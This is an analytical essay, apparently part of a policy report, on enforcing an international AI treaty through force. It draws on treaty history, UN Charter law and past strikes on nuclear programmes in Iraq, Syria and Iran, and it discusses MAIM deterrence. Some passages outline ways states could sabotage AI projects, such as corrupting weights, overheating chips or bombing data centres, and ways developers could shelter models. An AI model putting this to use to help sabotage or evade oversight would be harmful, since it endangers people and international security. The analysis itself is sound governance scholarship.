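Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960. Its Greek Cypriot majority and Turkish Cypriot minority shared power under a complicated constitution. Many Greek Cypriots had wanted union with Greece, and many Turkish Cypriots had wanted to divide the island. The Treaty of Guarantee ruled out both. Cyprus promised to maintain its independence and its constitution, and Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed them.

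If the treaty is breached, Article IV requires the three guarantors to first consult each other about the "representations or measures" needed. If they cannot act together, each may act alone, but only "with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" that the treaty created. Greece and Turkey don't dispute the text, which appears in both the Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Treaty of Guarantee* (2024) and the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Treaty Concerning The Establishment of The Republic of Cyprus*. The article is clear about whether and when one state may act alone, the question that divided Britain and France over the Ruhr.

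Article IV does not say whether "action" includes force. The Cyprus Mail opinion article *How Cyprus paid the price of vague wording* blames this omission for much of what followed, and says Article IV was the main reason Archbishop Makarios, later the first president, was reluctant to accept the settlement. Turkey has always maintained that Article IV permits military intervention. Greece and Cyprus disagree, and lawyers also argue over whether any treaty could validly permit it.

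On 15 July 1974, the Greek Cypriot National Guard, commanded by Greek officers and backed by the military government in Athens, overthrew Makarios and replaced him with Nikos Sampson, a supporter of union with Greece. The coup plainly violated the settlement, which Greece had guaranteed. The Turkish prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London two days later to propose joint action, as Article IV required. Britain declined, and on 20 July Turkish troops landed on the northern coast.

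Up to this point Turkey had a fairly strong case, at least if "action" includes force. The breach was real, Turkey had consulted Britain, and joint action had proved impossible. Within three days the Greek military government had collapsed and Sampson had resigned. The speaker of parliament, Glafcos Clerides, became acting president, as the constitution provided.

When peace talks in Geneva broke down on 14 August, Turkey launched a second, much larger offensive and took more than a third of the island. Well over 150,000 Greek Cypriots fled or were driven south, and most of the Turkish Cypriots in the south later moved north. In 1983 the Turkish Cypriot leadership declared a separate state, which only Turkey recognises, and Turkish troops are still there.

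Turkey can argue that removing Sampson did not restore the settlement of 1960. Power-sharing had broken down in the fighting of 1963–64, when Turkish Cypriots left the government, or were forced out, and many retreated into armed enclaves. On this view, a return to the position on 14 July 1974 would only have restored an earlier violation. But the settlement had expressly ruled out partition, and the second offensive produced one, so Turkey cannot easily present the result as re-establishing the state of affairs of 1960.

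The MIRI draft's ban on annexation and permanent occupation might not have made Turkey leave northern Cyprus, because Turkey never formally annexed it and has always had a reason to keep troops there. A firm withdrawal date that only a treaty body could extend would be harder to evade. Troops who seized a chip cluster might need days or weeks to remove the hardware, so a treaty could set a deadline of about that length.

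Greece's part in the coup also shows a weakness in the duty to consult. Article IV required Turkey to consult the Greek government, which had backed the violation. In an AI agreement between two countries, the wronged party could consult only the violator, so a similar duty would do little more than give the violator advance warning.

### The naval escalator clauses

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set limits on how many cruisers, destroyers and submarines the United States, Britain and Japan could have. France and Italy signed the treaty but did not accept them. The British in particular worried that they would be held to the limits while the French and Italian fleets grew.

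Article 21, which became known as an escalator clause, let a party exceed its limits if, in its own opinion, naval construction by an outside country materially affected its security. It first had to notify the other two parties, specifying the increase it needed and its reasons. The others could then make a proportionate increase, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. No party had to prove that anyone had broken a rule, because France and Italy were free to build what they liked.

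The second treaty, which the United States, Britain and France signed in March 1936, limited the size of ships rather than the size of fleets. Japan had walked out of the talks. The text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* set a maximum of 35,000 tons for a battleship. Article 25 allowed the parties to exceed this limit if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke it. The procedure was slower than in 1930:

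1. A party that wanted to exceed the limit notified the others, stating exactly what it proposed to do and why.
2. The parties then consulted, with the aim of keeping any departure from the limits as small as possible.
3. After ninety days each party could depart from the limits as far as it thought its security required, unless they had agreed otherwise.
4. Even then, each party had to send the others the details of a new ship before it began building.

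A party that considered itself threatened by cruiser construction could act sooner. Article 6 let it build larger cruisers as soon as it had notified the others, who immediately gained the same right.

A separate rule in the treaty limited battleship guns to a calibre of 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the earlier Washington naval treaty failed to accept the lower figure by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, so the higher limit applied without a further vote or notice. This rule already allowed the 16-inch guns of the American North Carolina class, although Military Wiki, a volunteer-written encyclopedia, attributes them to the escalator clause.

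The parties used Article 25 in 1938. They had heard reports that Japan was building battleships above 35,000 tons, and in February they asked it for an assurance that it was not. Japan refused. The parties had no proof, but they treated the refusal as sufficient reason to act and exchanged formal notices at the end of March. On 30 June, after the ninety days had passed, they agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons. They had to negotiate this figure because the treaty contained no automatic increase in tonnage, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. Britain said it would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being.

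Japan had begun building the Yamato in November 1937. The ship displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, so the new limit was still far too low for the parties to match it. The clause could not restrain Japan, which was outside the treaty, and the war in Europe soon made the limits irrelevant. The clause had the modest benefit of letting three governments respond to a threat without abandoning their agreement, while each knew how far the others might go.

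An AI treaty could copy the procedure for responding to countries that never joined. If a non-party built a model above the limit, the parties could agree on a higher limit for themselves, notify each other of any larger training run and keep their inspectors in place. This would be more orderly than suspending the treaty, but like any response in kind it would add to the danger.

The ninety-day wait would be too long for a hidden training run but would suit slower developments, such as building a new chip factory or large data centre, which satellites could spot many months before the site opened.

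### Weak evidence for a new treaty

If paragraph 18 had said either "each Government acting separately" or "all the interested Powers acting together", Britain and France would have had much less to argue about in the Ruhr dispute. More precise wording probably would not have changed the result in the other military cases. Bad drafting did not keep France out of the Rhineland, and Turkey went beyond the purpose that Article IV clearly stated.

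States invaded when the target was much weaker and held back when they expected a serious fight. If this pattern held for AI, Article XII would be used against small countries and rarely against China or the United States. But the pattern rests on only three military cases, two of which involved Germany between the world wars, and each outcome has other explanations. Poincaré had domestic reasons to look firm, and Ecevit had to consider a Turkish minority in Cyprus that had suffered violence for years.

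None of these treaties involved an attack on a nuclear-armed state or a violation that could be completed within two weeks. The naval clauses authorised shipbuilding rather than force, so they cannot show how a government would respond to an air strike on its territory.

The cases are also unrepresentative, because historians remember enforcement clauses that led to an invasion or a humiliating failure to act. Nobody would have needed to invoke a clause that deterred every violation, so it would have left little trace in the record.

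## Can a treaty make an attack on a violator lawful?

France's rights in the Ruhr and the Rhineland came from treaties signed before 1945. Since then the UN Charter has banned most uses of force, and a new treaty cannot simply override it. A clause that let one party bomb another's data centre on its own judgment would probably not make the attack lawful. A narrower clause, under which the parties would vote on each attack, has a respectable legal case, but even lawyers who favour the idea think the question is close.

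### What the Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to threaten or use force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". The ban also protects states that have broken other rules, so China would not lose its protection by hiding a training run.

The UN Charter makes two relevant exceptions to its ban on force. Under Article 51, a state may defend itself or another state "if an armed attack occurs", and must report its actions to the Security Council. Under Chapter VII, the Council may authorise force against a threat to peace. Lawyers also accept that a state can consent to foreign military action on its territory, although the Charter doesn't mention this.

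When two treaties conflict, the later one normally prevails between states that have joined both. But under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter obligations prevail over those in any other agreement, even a later one. The parties to an AI treaty therefore can't create a new exception to the Charter's ban on force, in Article 2(4), by writing one into their treaty. They have to fit their clause into an existing exception or show that the attack would not breach Article 2(4).

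The answer affects who may lawfully use force in response. If an American strike on the building in western China were lawful, China would have no right to respond with force. If it were unlawful, China could defend itself, and Russia could lawfully help.

### Self-defence

The MIRI draft's *Article XII* relies on this right.

Training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that a state may arm itself as it likes unless it has accepted a limit. A state that exceeds an agreed limit breaks a treaty, but doing so is not in itself an attack.

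Many lawyers accept that a state may also act against an imminent attack. The traditional test comes from an 1837 incident in which British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the Caroline, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Koplow (2016) explains in *You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat* that, under this test, a state may not strike while negotiation could still work or while the attack remains speculative.

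The hidden run would not meet this test, because the United States would still have time to demand that China stop. A more basic problem is that China may not be planning to attack anyone. MIRI's main fear is that people would lose control of a superintelligence, and an accident is not an armed attack, no matter how many people it kills. When the United States claimed self-defence against Iran in a case decided in 2003, the International Court of Justice asked whether Iran had specifically aimed at American ships. The American argument would be stronger with evidence that China meant to use the finished model to disable American weapons.

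Some governments interpret imminence more loosely. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief lawyer at the British Foreign Office, proposed that a state should also weigh the probability of an attack, its likely scale, and whether there would be a later chance to stop it with less harm. Britain's attorney general endorsed similar factors in 2017. Bethlehem was writing about terrorist groups, but his approach would help the American case, because someone could copy the model elsewhere as soon as the run ended. But the probability of disaster would still be a guess, and the approach assumes that somebody intends an attack.

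Critics answer that Article 51 refers to an attack that "occurs", and that looser readings would excuse almost any strike on a feared rival. China could use such a reading to justify bombing an American data centre, with or without a treaty.

In the MIRI draft, the parties recognise that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten them all, a statement meant to settle the matter. Under the law of treaties, a later agreement can settle the meaning of an earlier treaty if it is between the parties to that treaty. The UN Charter has 193 parties, so a declaration by forty of them would not change Article 51 for everyone else, though it would make it awkward for those forty to complain about a strike.

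### Reactions to the strikes on Iran

The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 show how governments respond when a state relies on a broad reading of self-defence to attack a weapons programme. In June 2025 Israel told the Security Council that it was acting against an existential and imminent threat from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The United States joined the attacks nine days later and said it was helping to defend Israel.

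President Macron of France said the American strikes had no legal basis, although he shared their aim. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, saw no reason to criticise them, while Russia and China condemned them. Many international lawyers doubted that the threat was imminent, since Iran had no bomb. Some defenders of the strikes argued that Israel and Iran had been in an armed conflict since they exchanged missile fire in 2024, so Israel didn't need to show that a new attack was coming. This argument would not help the United States in the test case, because it is not in an armed conflict with China.

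The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to continue. In the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, the lawyer Davit Khachatryan argues that neither Charter exception applied, because the Council had not authorised force and Iran was not attacking either country. He adds that President Trump's stated goal of regime change was unlawful in itself. Khachatryan's reading of the Charter is conventional, though he is a fierce critic of American policy.

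Khachatryan reports that Britain, France and Germany jointly called on Iran to negotiate and avoided saying whether the strikes were lawful. Australia's prime minister supported the strikes as a way to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Khachatryan thinks such responses legitimise the idea that a state may attack because of what it thinks a rival might one day be able to do.

That probably goes too far, because a government can avoid a legal question without taking a position on it. But governments do seem less willing to object than they once were. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, condemned it unanimously. Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007 drew much less criticism, which Koplow attributes partly to both countries' secrecy. An American government that bombed a Chinese data centre might therefore expect some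 of its allies to stay quiet even without an enforcement clause.

### Consent given in advance

A clause could instead rely on consent. By ratifying the treaty, China would agree in advance that others could attack its AI hardware if it cheated.

Consent is a powerful justification because, according to Wippman's *Military Intervention, Regional Organizations, and Host-State Consent*, the law prohibits intervention against a state's will. In 1964 British troops put down an army mutiny in Tanganyika at the president's request, and hardly anyone at the UN objected. The Soviet Union also claimed to have been invited into Hungary in 1956 and Afghanistan in 1979. Other governments rejected those claims because they thought the invitations were fabricated or coerced, but they didn't dispute that a genuine invitation would have justified the interventions.

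In those cases the troops had come, or claimed to have come, to help the government. Under an AI treaty, an earlier government's consent would have to override the objections of the government under attack. Wippman found "considerable uncertainty" about whether consent given in a treaty can do this.

Hathaway, Brower and colleagues (2013), in *Consent-Based Humanitarian Intervention*, argue that a treaty can make an attack on a violator lawful. One of their main examples is Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, which gives the Union the right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Union's Assembly must first approve the intervention, by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. Hathaway and colleagues compare a state that joins such a treaty to a sailor who ties himself to the mast, because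 it uses its sovereignty now to guard against its own later failure. In their view, an intervention the state has agreed to does not violate its sovereignty, so Article 2(4) of the UN Charter does not apply and there is no conflict for Article 103 to resolve.

Koplow extends the argument to a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, which is much closer to an AI limit. He thinks nuclear powers could not safely disarm if one permanent member of the Security Council could block action against a violator. He would let a new treaty body authorise force, probably by a supermajority and with no vetoes. He concludes that this would be lawful but calls it "a close case", because it would require states to give up permanent control over both their armaments and the use of force against them.

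One objection is that Article 53 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. Two governments could not legalise slavery or torture by treaty, and most lawyers think the ban on aggressive force has the same status. When the United States invaded Panama in 1989, it cited treaties that let it protect the Panama Canal. Louis Henkin, a leading American scholar of international law, replied that a treaty authorising such an invasion would be void. Wippman partly disagreed, thinking Panama could validly give a limited consent of this kind.

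Supporters of advance consent reply that the peremptory norm bans only force used without consent. That is reasonable when only the state's own rights are at stake, but the engineers inside the data centre haven't consented. In *Consent Is Not Enough*, Hathaway and other lawyers argue that a state's authority to consent is limited. The Chinese government could not lawfully kill its own engineers for exceeding a computing limit, so it is hard to see how it could authorise the United States to do so. It would have a much stronger claim to authorise destroying hardware in an empty building.

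Another objection is that a state can withdraw its consent. Yoram Dinstein and Eliav Lieblich, both specialists in the law on the use of force, argue that it may do so at any time, whatever the treaty says. If they are right, the clause would fail when it was needed, because China would withdraw its consent before the attack.

Hathaway and colleagues argue that a state can't withdraw its treaty consent to force at the last minute, any more than it can escape Security Council action by renouncing the UN Charter the night before. They think a state must follow the treaty's own exit rules, and they recommend a year's notice. They also cite a 2005 International Court of Justice judgment that Congo needed no formalities to withdraw its consent to the presence of Ugandan troops. No treaty had established that consent, so they infer that consent given by treaty would be harder to withdraw, but the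 Court didn't decide that question. The comparison with the Charter is also imperfect, since the Charter expressly gives the Council power to use force, while the consent argument is meant to get around the Charter's limits.

Hathaway and colleagues also ask whether a government that is violating its citizens' rights can still speak for its state. That argument would not help against China, because the Chinese government would be in full control of the country when it objected.

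The MIRI draft goes further than either argument for advance consent. Hathaway and colleagues want majority votes and open deliberation to keep powerful states from abusing the right to intervene. They criticise a West African agreement because as few as four governments could authorise an intervention. The MIRI clause requires only one. Koplow calls a strike by a self-appointed state unlawful even if most parties to a treaty welcome it. The MIRI draft also leaves a state open to attack after it withdraws from the treaty. Koplow would accept irrevocable consent, but he describes permanence as the hardest part of his argument.

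The African Union has never used Article 4(h), so there is little practice to settle the question. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council threatened to recommend an intervention if Burundi did not accept a peacekeeping force. Burundi refused, and the next month African leaders decided not to send troops without its agreement.

### Security Council authorisation

The Security Council could provide the firmest legal basis, because it can authorize force without an armed attack or the target's consent. It only has to find a threat to peace, and it has wide discretion in deciding what counts as one. In 2004 it declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to be such a threat and ordered every state to adopt controls. It could treat the development of superintelligence the same way.

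China would veto a resolution against itself. The Charter makes a state abstain from some votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but not from votes on enforcement. In 1946, the United States tried to solve this problem for nuclear weapons. Its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed international control of atomic energy, with no veto for a state that broke the rules. He feared there would be no time for debate after a violation, and warned that "to delay may be to die". His plan was never adopted, as the Cold War was beginning. Amending the Charter to limit the veto would require the consent of all five permanent members.

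The Council could instead authorise force before any violation, in a resolution adopted when the treaty took effect. As with the snapback on Iran, the veto would then favour enforcement. China could later cancel the authorisation only through a new resolution, which the United States could veto. China would have to accept the arrangement at the start, but it would give up no more than if it ratified the MIRI clause.

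But states can abuse an old authorisation. In 2003 the United States and Britain claimed that a 1990 resolution on Iraq still permitted them to invade because Iraq had broken the ceasefire terms. France, Russia and many others rejected this. A resolution for an AI treaty would need to specify who decides whether a violation has occurred, what the parties may attack and when their authority expires.

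The veto also protects a permanent member that attacks unlawfully. Khachatryan notes that the Security Council held an emergency session after American forces raided Caracas in January 2026, but nobody proposed a resolution because the United States would have vetoed it.

### Countries outside the treaty

A treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not agreed to it. The MIRI clause would also allow attacks on non-parties, but advance consent can't justify these because non-parties have given none. Koplow accepts the same limit for his nuclear treaty and leaves the Security Council to deal with countries that refuse to join.

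A similar difficulty arose during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States relied on a resolution of the Organization of American States to justify its naval blockade. The legal scholar Quincy Wright pointed out that the resolution might justify action against Cuba, which was a member, but not against the Soviet ships the blockade was meant to stop. The same problem could arise under an AI treaty if its members tried to seize a non-party's ship carrying chips to a violator.

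Non-parties may still have some duties. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article, argues that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI, based partly on the human right to life. If courts accepted this, a government that allowed reckless AI development would be breaking the law even if it had not joined any treaty. Other states could demand that it stop, and might be able to take countermeasures. They still could not bomb it, because Article 2(4) also protects states that break the law.

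A coalition cannot bind holdouts to the treaty by unlawfully threatening force, because the Vienna Convention makes a treaty obtained that way void. Economic pressure does not generally void a treaty, so the coalition would do better to offer or withhold chips.

### Cyber sabotage

Article 2(4) bans only force, which leaves more room for sabotage. Lawyers usually judge a cyber operation by whether its effects are comparable to those of a physical attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes that states deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to disable them, mentions several methods, only some of which would count as force. Corrupting a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would ruin the run but leave the computers intact, so it would probably not count as force. Disrupting the cooling system until the chips burned out probably would. Cutting the power could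 kill people if a hospital used the same supply.

It is not settled when a cyber operation counts as a use of force or an armed attack. Legal experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn thought that Stuxnet was a use of force because it wrecked centrifuges, but they disagreed over whether it was an armed attack. France said in 2019 that it did not rule out treating even a cyber operation without physical effects as a use of force.

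An enforcement clause could change the law most clearly for sabotage that falls short of force. Without one, the United States would have to justify corrupting a Chinese training run as a countermeasure, which normally requires notice and would give China time to protect its computers. A treaty could waive the notice for such sabotage without conflicting with Article 2(4). The waiver would not cover computers in a country outside the treaty.

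### What a clause could change

A clause based on self-defence would add very little legal support for an attack by one party alone. If Article 51 already permits the attack, the United States doesn't need the clause, and if it doesn't, Article 103 prevents the clause from permitting it. A clause based on advance consent would give the United States an argument it would otherwise lack, though a court might well reject it.

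That argument would be stronger if a treaty body had to approve each attack and the suspected violator had no vote. The African Union's Peace and Security Council already excludes members from decisions about conflicts that involve them. The argument would also be stronger if the treaty limited attacks to hardware, required a warning so that staff could leave, and let a state withdraw its consent after a reasonable notice period. The warning would be hard to combine with a surprise attack on a two-week training run, but a few hours might be enough time to evacuate a building and too little to move thousands of chips.

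The MIRI draft also has the parties agree that a proper Protective Action is not an act of aggression. This would not stop the Security Council from deciding otherwise. China also probably could not sign away its right of self-defence, which Article 51 calls "inherent".

The clause could matter politically even if most lawyers thought it invalid. Governments that had ratified it would find it harder to condemn an American strike or impose sanctions in response, as Scher and colleagues intend. China also could not claim that it had never been warned. But if Chinese leaders believed the strike was unlawful, they would also believe they had a right to answer it with force.

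## Have attacks on weapons programmes stopped them, and would they stop an AI project?

Since 1981 governments have bombed or sabotaged weapons programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. The attacks usually destroyed the buildings or machines they targeted, but only Syria's programme seems to have ended as a result. An AI project could be harder to stop, because its most valuable product is a computer file that its owners can copy.

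The delays in the table are rough, and several are estimates by the attackers' own officials.

| Attack | Target | Estimated delay | What the attacked state did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, June 1981 | Osirak, an unfinished reactor | Disputed | Began a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium |
| US and Britain on Iraq, December 1998 | Missile factories and suspected weapons sites | At least a year for missiles, according to American officials | Kept inspectors out for almost four years |
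| Israel on Syria, September 2007 | An unfinished reactor | Apparently permanent | Cleared the site and denied it had been a reactor |
| Stuxnet on Iran, around 2009–10 | Centrifuges at Natanz | From very little to about two years | Replaced the machines and installed many more |
| Israel and US on Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment plants and other nuclear sites | About six months | Suspended cooperation with inspectors |
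| US and Israel on Iran, from February 2026 | Mainly conventional forces, with some nuclear sites | No measurable addition after two months | Limited inspectors to one power station |

### Iraq and Syria

Osirak was a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad. Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs, and destroyed it on 7 June 1981, before it started up. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted inspections.

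In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes from Iraqi sources that the attack prompted Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who later defected, said the staff grew from 400 to 7,000, although other specialists have questioned his reliability. The attack forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was slower and more difficult, but Braut-Hegghammer finds that a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

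Defenders of the strike point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. They think Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons all along and that the Osirak reactor would have brought him closer to them. But the reactor was poorly suited to making large amounts of plutonium, and Iraq could hardly have done so without French technicians or inspectors noticing. Braut-Hegghammer's account fits this evidence better, though nobody can know what Saddam would have ordered if the reactor had survived.

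The secret programme was also harder to attack. In 1991 an American-led coalition bombed Iraq for about six weeks but missed much of the programme because the planners did not know where it was. Inspectors found and dismantled the rest after the war.

By December 1998 Iraq was obstructing those inspectors. They left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox. Inspectors did not return until November 2002. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stocks and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Inspectors might have established this before the invasion if they had kept working during the four years they were away.

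The clearest success is Israel's attack on Syria. On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor. As far as anyone knows, Syria never tried to build another. It had only one reactor, apparently depended on North Korean help and was too weak to risk a war. From 2011 a civil war would have made a second attempt very difficult anyway.

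Secrecy probably helped as well. Israel did not admit the strike until 2018, so the Syrian government could play down the attack and had less need to retaliate. The duty in Article XII of the MIRI draft to acknowledge an attack would make it harder to play one down.

### Iran

The Stuxnet program disabled about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. American officials said that sabotage had set Iran back by up to two years, but outside analysts doubted this because Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising in 2010. By 2013 Iran had installed about twice as many centrifuges as before.

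Bombing did far more damage. Israel attacked from 13 to 24 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, the three main nuclear sites. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) cites an estimate that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges. American intelligence agencies had thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. They now estimate nine months to a year, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*.

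These figures are for breakout time, which starts only when Iran decides to build a bomb. The strikes may have delayed the programme as a whole by much longer. In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said he had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged sites, according to Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes*. Earlier that year, the American director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran had not tried to rebuild its enrichment capability, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*. But both statements depend on what outsiders can see, and Iran has been strengthening what remains. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* found that Iran had reopened and better protected at least one tunnel entrance at Isfahan within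 five months of the strikes.

Iran's most dangerous nuclear material may have survived the attacks. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026) explains that Iran kept most of its highly enriched uranium in canisters about the size of a scuba tank. Iran had warned the IAEA that it would move its nuclear material if anyone attacked, and it said on 16 June 2025 that it had done so. The IAEA thinks about half the stockpile is in tunnels at Isfahan, which are reportedly too deep for the largest American conventional bomb to destroy.

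The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. They damaged the entrances to the underground plant at Natanz, according to Arab News' *IAEA confirms entrances to Iran’s Natanz enrichment plant were bombed* (2026). In late March a strike put a heavy-water plant at Khondab out of operation, the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* reported. But after two months of war, American intelligence had not changed its estimate of Iran's breakout time, according to the Miami Herald. The American strikes had mostly targeted conventional forces, leaders and military industry, and few major nuclear targets remained that bombers could destroy safely.

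Both rounds of attacks also reduced what inspectors knew. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July 2025, according to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian site Tabnak. On the eve of the second war, the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported that Iran had since allowed at least one visit to almost every undamaged site, but none to the bombed ones. That war stopped all inspections. The IAEA (2026) said in June that it had resumed them only at the Bushehr power station and could no longer account for the nuclear material at the bombed sites from one check to the next. In November it still could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

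The timing of Israel's first attack made this worse. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked. Inspectors have never been inside, and the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*. Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces threats of further attack.

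The attacks have not made Iran noticeably more willing to compromise either. In July 2026 American intelligence analysts thought the continuing strikes were unlikely to soften its negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). In November Iranian MPs debated changing the country's nuclear doctrine and leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Iran may yet respond as Iraq did after Osirak, and it would start with far more enriched uranium than Iraq had.

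### When attacks have worked

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied a much larger set of cases in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), which covers attacks and serious plans for attacks between 1941 and 2000, including wartime raids. They found that governments were more likely to consider force against a country if they had recently fought it, if its foreign policy interests differed from theirs, or if its government was highly autocratic. Their follow-up, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), found that attacks had mixed results. Some delayed a programme, but success depended heavily on finding and destroying facilities that the target needed and could not quickly replace.

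That condition helps explain the difference between Syria and Iran. Syria's programme relied on one building, whereas Iran had thousands of centrifuges, the ability to make more and a stockpile it could move.

None of the countries attacked in these cases had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, before China's first test, and decided against it. An American attack on the building in western China would carry far greater risks now that China has a large nuclear arsenal.

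### What would an attack on an AI project destroy?

A large data centre has some of the weaknesses of a reactor. It costs billions of dollars, takes a year or more to build and needs a lot of power, so satellites can usually find it. Its chips are also hard to replace. After Osirak, Iraq never obtained another reactor from France, and a country that lost its AI chips might likewise be unable to buy more from abroad. China could replace lost chips more easily than most countries because it makes its own, although they are less advanced than the best foreign ones.

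The visibility of a prohibited project depends on the treaty's limit, however. A thousand chips could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in under two weeks, and they would need only a little over a megawatt of power, including cooling. Many hospitals and factories use as much. A strict limit would therefore prohibit projects too small to stand out from above, and an attacker might never find them.

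The finished model is even easier to protect from an attack than Iran's uranium. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Iran had to move its canisters and could keep each one in only one place, whereas an AI developer could keep copies of a model in several cities, and these would survive the destruction of the original data centre. Developers also save a model's progress at intervals during training. If they kept those files elsewhere, an attack would destroy the computers but perhaps only a few hours of training progress.

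The surviving copy would still need chips to run on. A violator that had lost its main cluster might run a few copies of the model, but not the huge number needed to automate research or run a large cyber campaign. An attack could therefore limit what a dangerous model did, at least for a while. It would help less if the danger were people losing control of the model, since one copy on a modest cluster might be enough for that to happen.

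Methods and expertise would also survive an attack. The Miami Herald article quotes David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, as saying that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". He was referring to Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists, which he thinks has made it less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. Apart from the moral objections, killing researchers would probably work less well against AI, because many people in many countries understand the basic methods and can publish or share improvements within days.

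The threat of attack would also change how governments built data centres. Iran's nuclear chief says his country put sites underground because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible. A government that expected an attack could put its chips in tunnels or divide training among several sites. Either would make training slower and more expensive, which would help the other side somewhat, but would also make the next attack less likely to succeed.

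An attack would work best before training began, while the chips were still in one place and there was no model to copy. Israel likewise struck both reactors before they began operating. But the evidence of a violation would also be weakest then, because a building full of idle chips might be meant for permitted work.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, argues that governments will threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not a treaty allows it. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang wrote the paper. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

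The argument for deterrence begins with a government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone may die. If it keeps control, it may gain overwhelming power over other countries. Either way, the threatened government has a strong reason to disable the project. It could start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every major power expects this, none gains much by racing ahead, so each holds back.

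The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. During the Cold War neither side could stop a nuclear attack, but each could destroy the attacker afterwards. MAIM works mainly by denying a rival the benefits of its AI project, so a state has to be able to stop the project, and perhaps to stop it again when the rival rebuilds. The record of attacks on weapons programmes in Iraq and Iran is not encouraging about whether a state could do this.

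Critics have also asked what would provoke an attack. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation question the idea, partly because governments would struggle to tell when a rival was close to a decisive advance. AI improves gradually, and an ordinary commercial model may differ only in degree from one that alarms a rival.

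Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They would focus deterrence on projects in which AI systems do AI research largely without people, which could produce very fast progress, and they argue that deterrence can work without a perfectly precise line. Cold War governments did live with much ambiguity. But an observer outside a data centre would find it hard to tell how much of the research inside was automated, so this line might be difficult to apply even if it were clearly defined.

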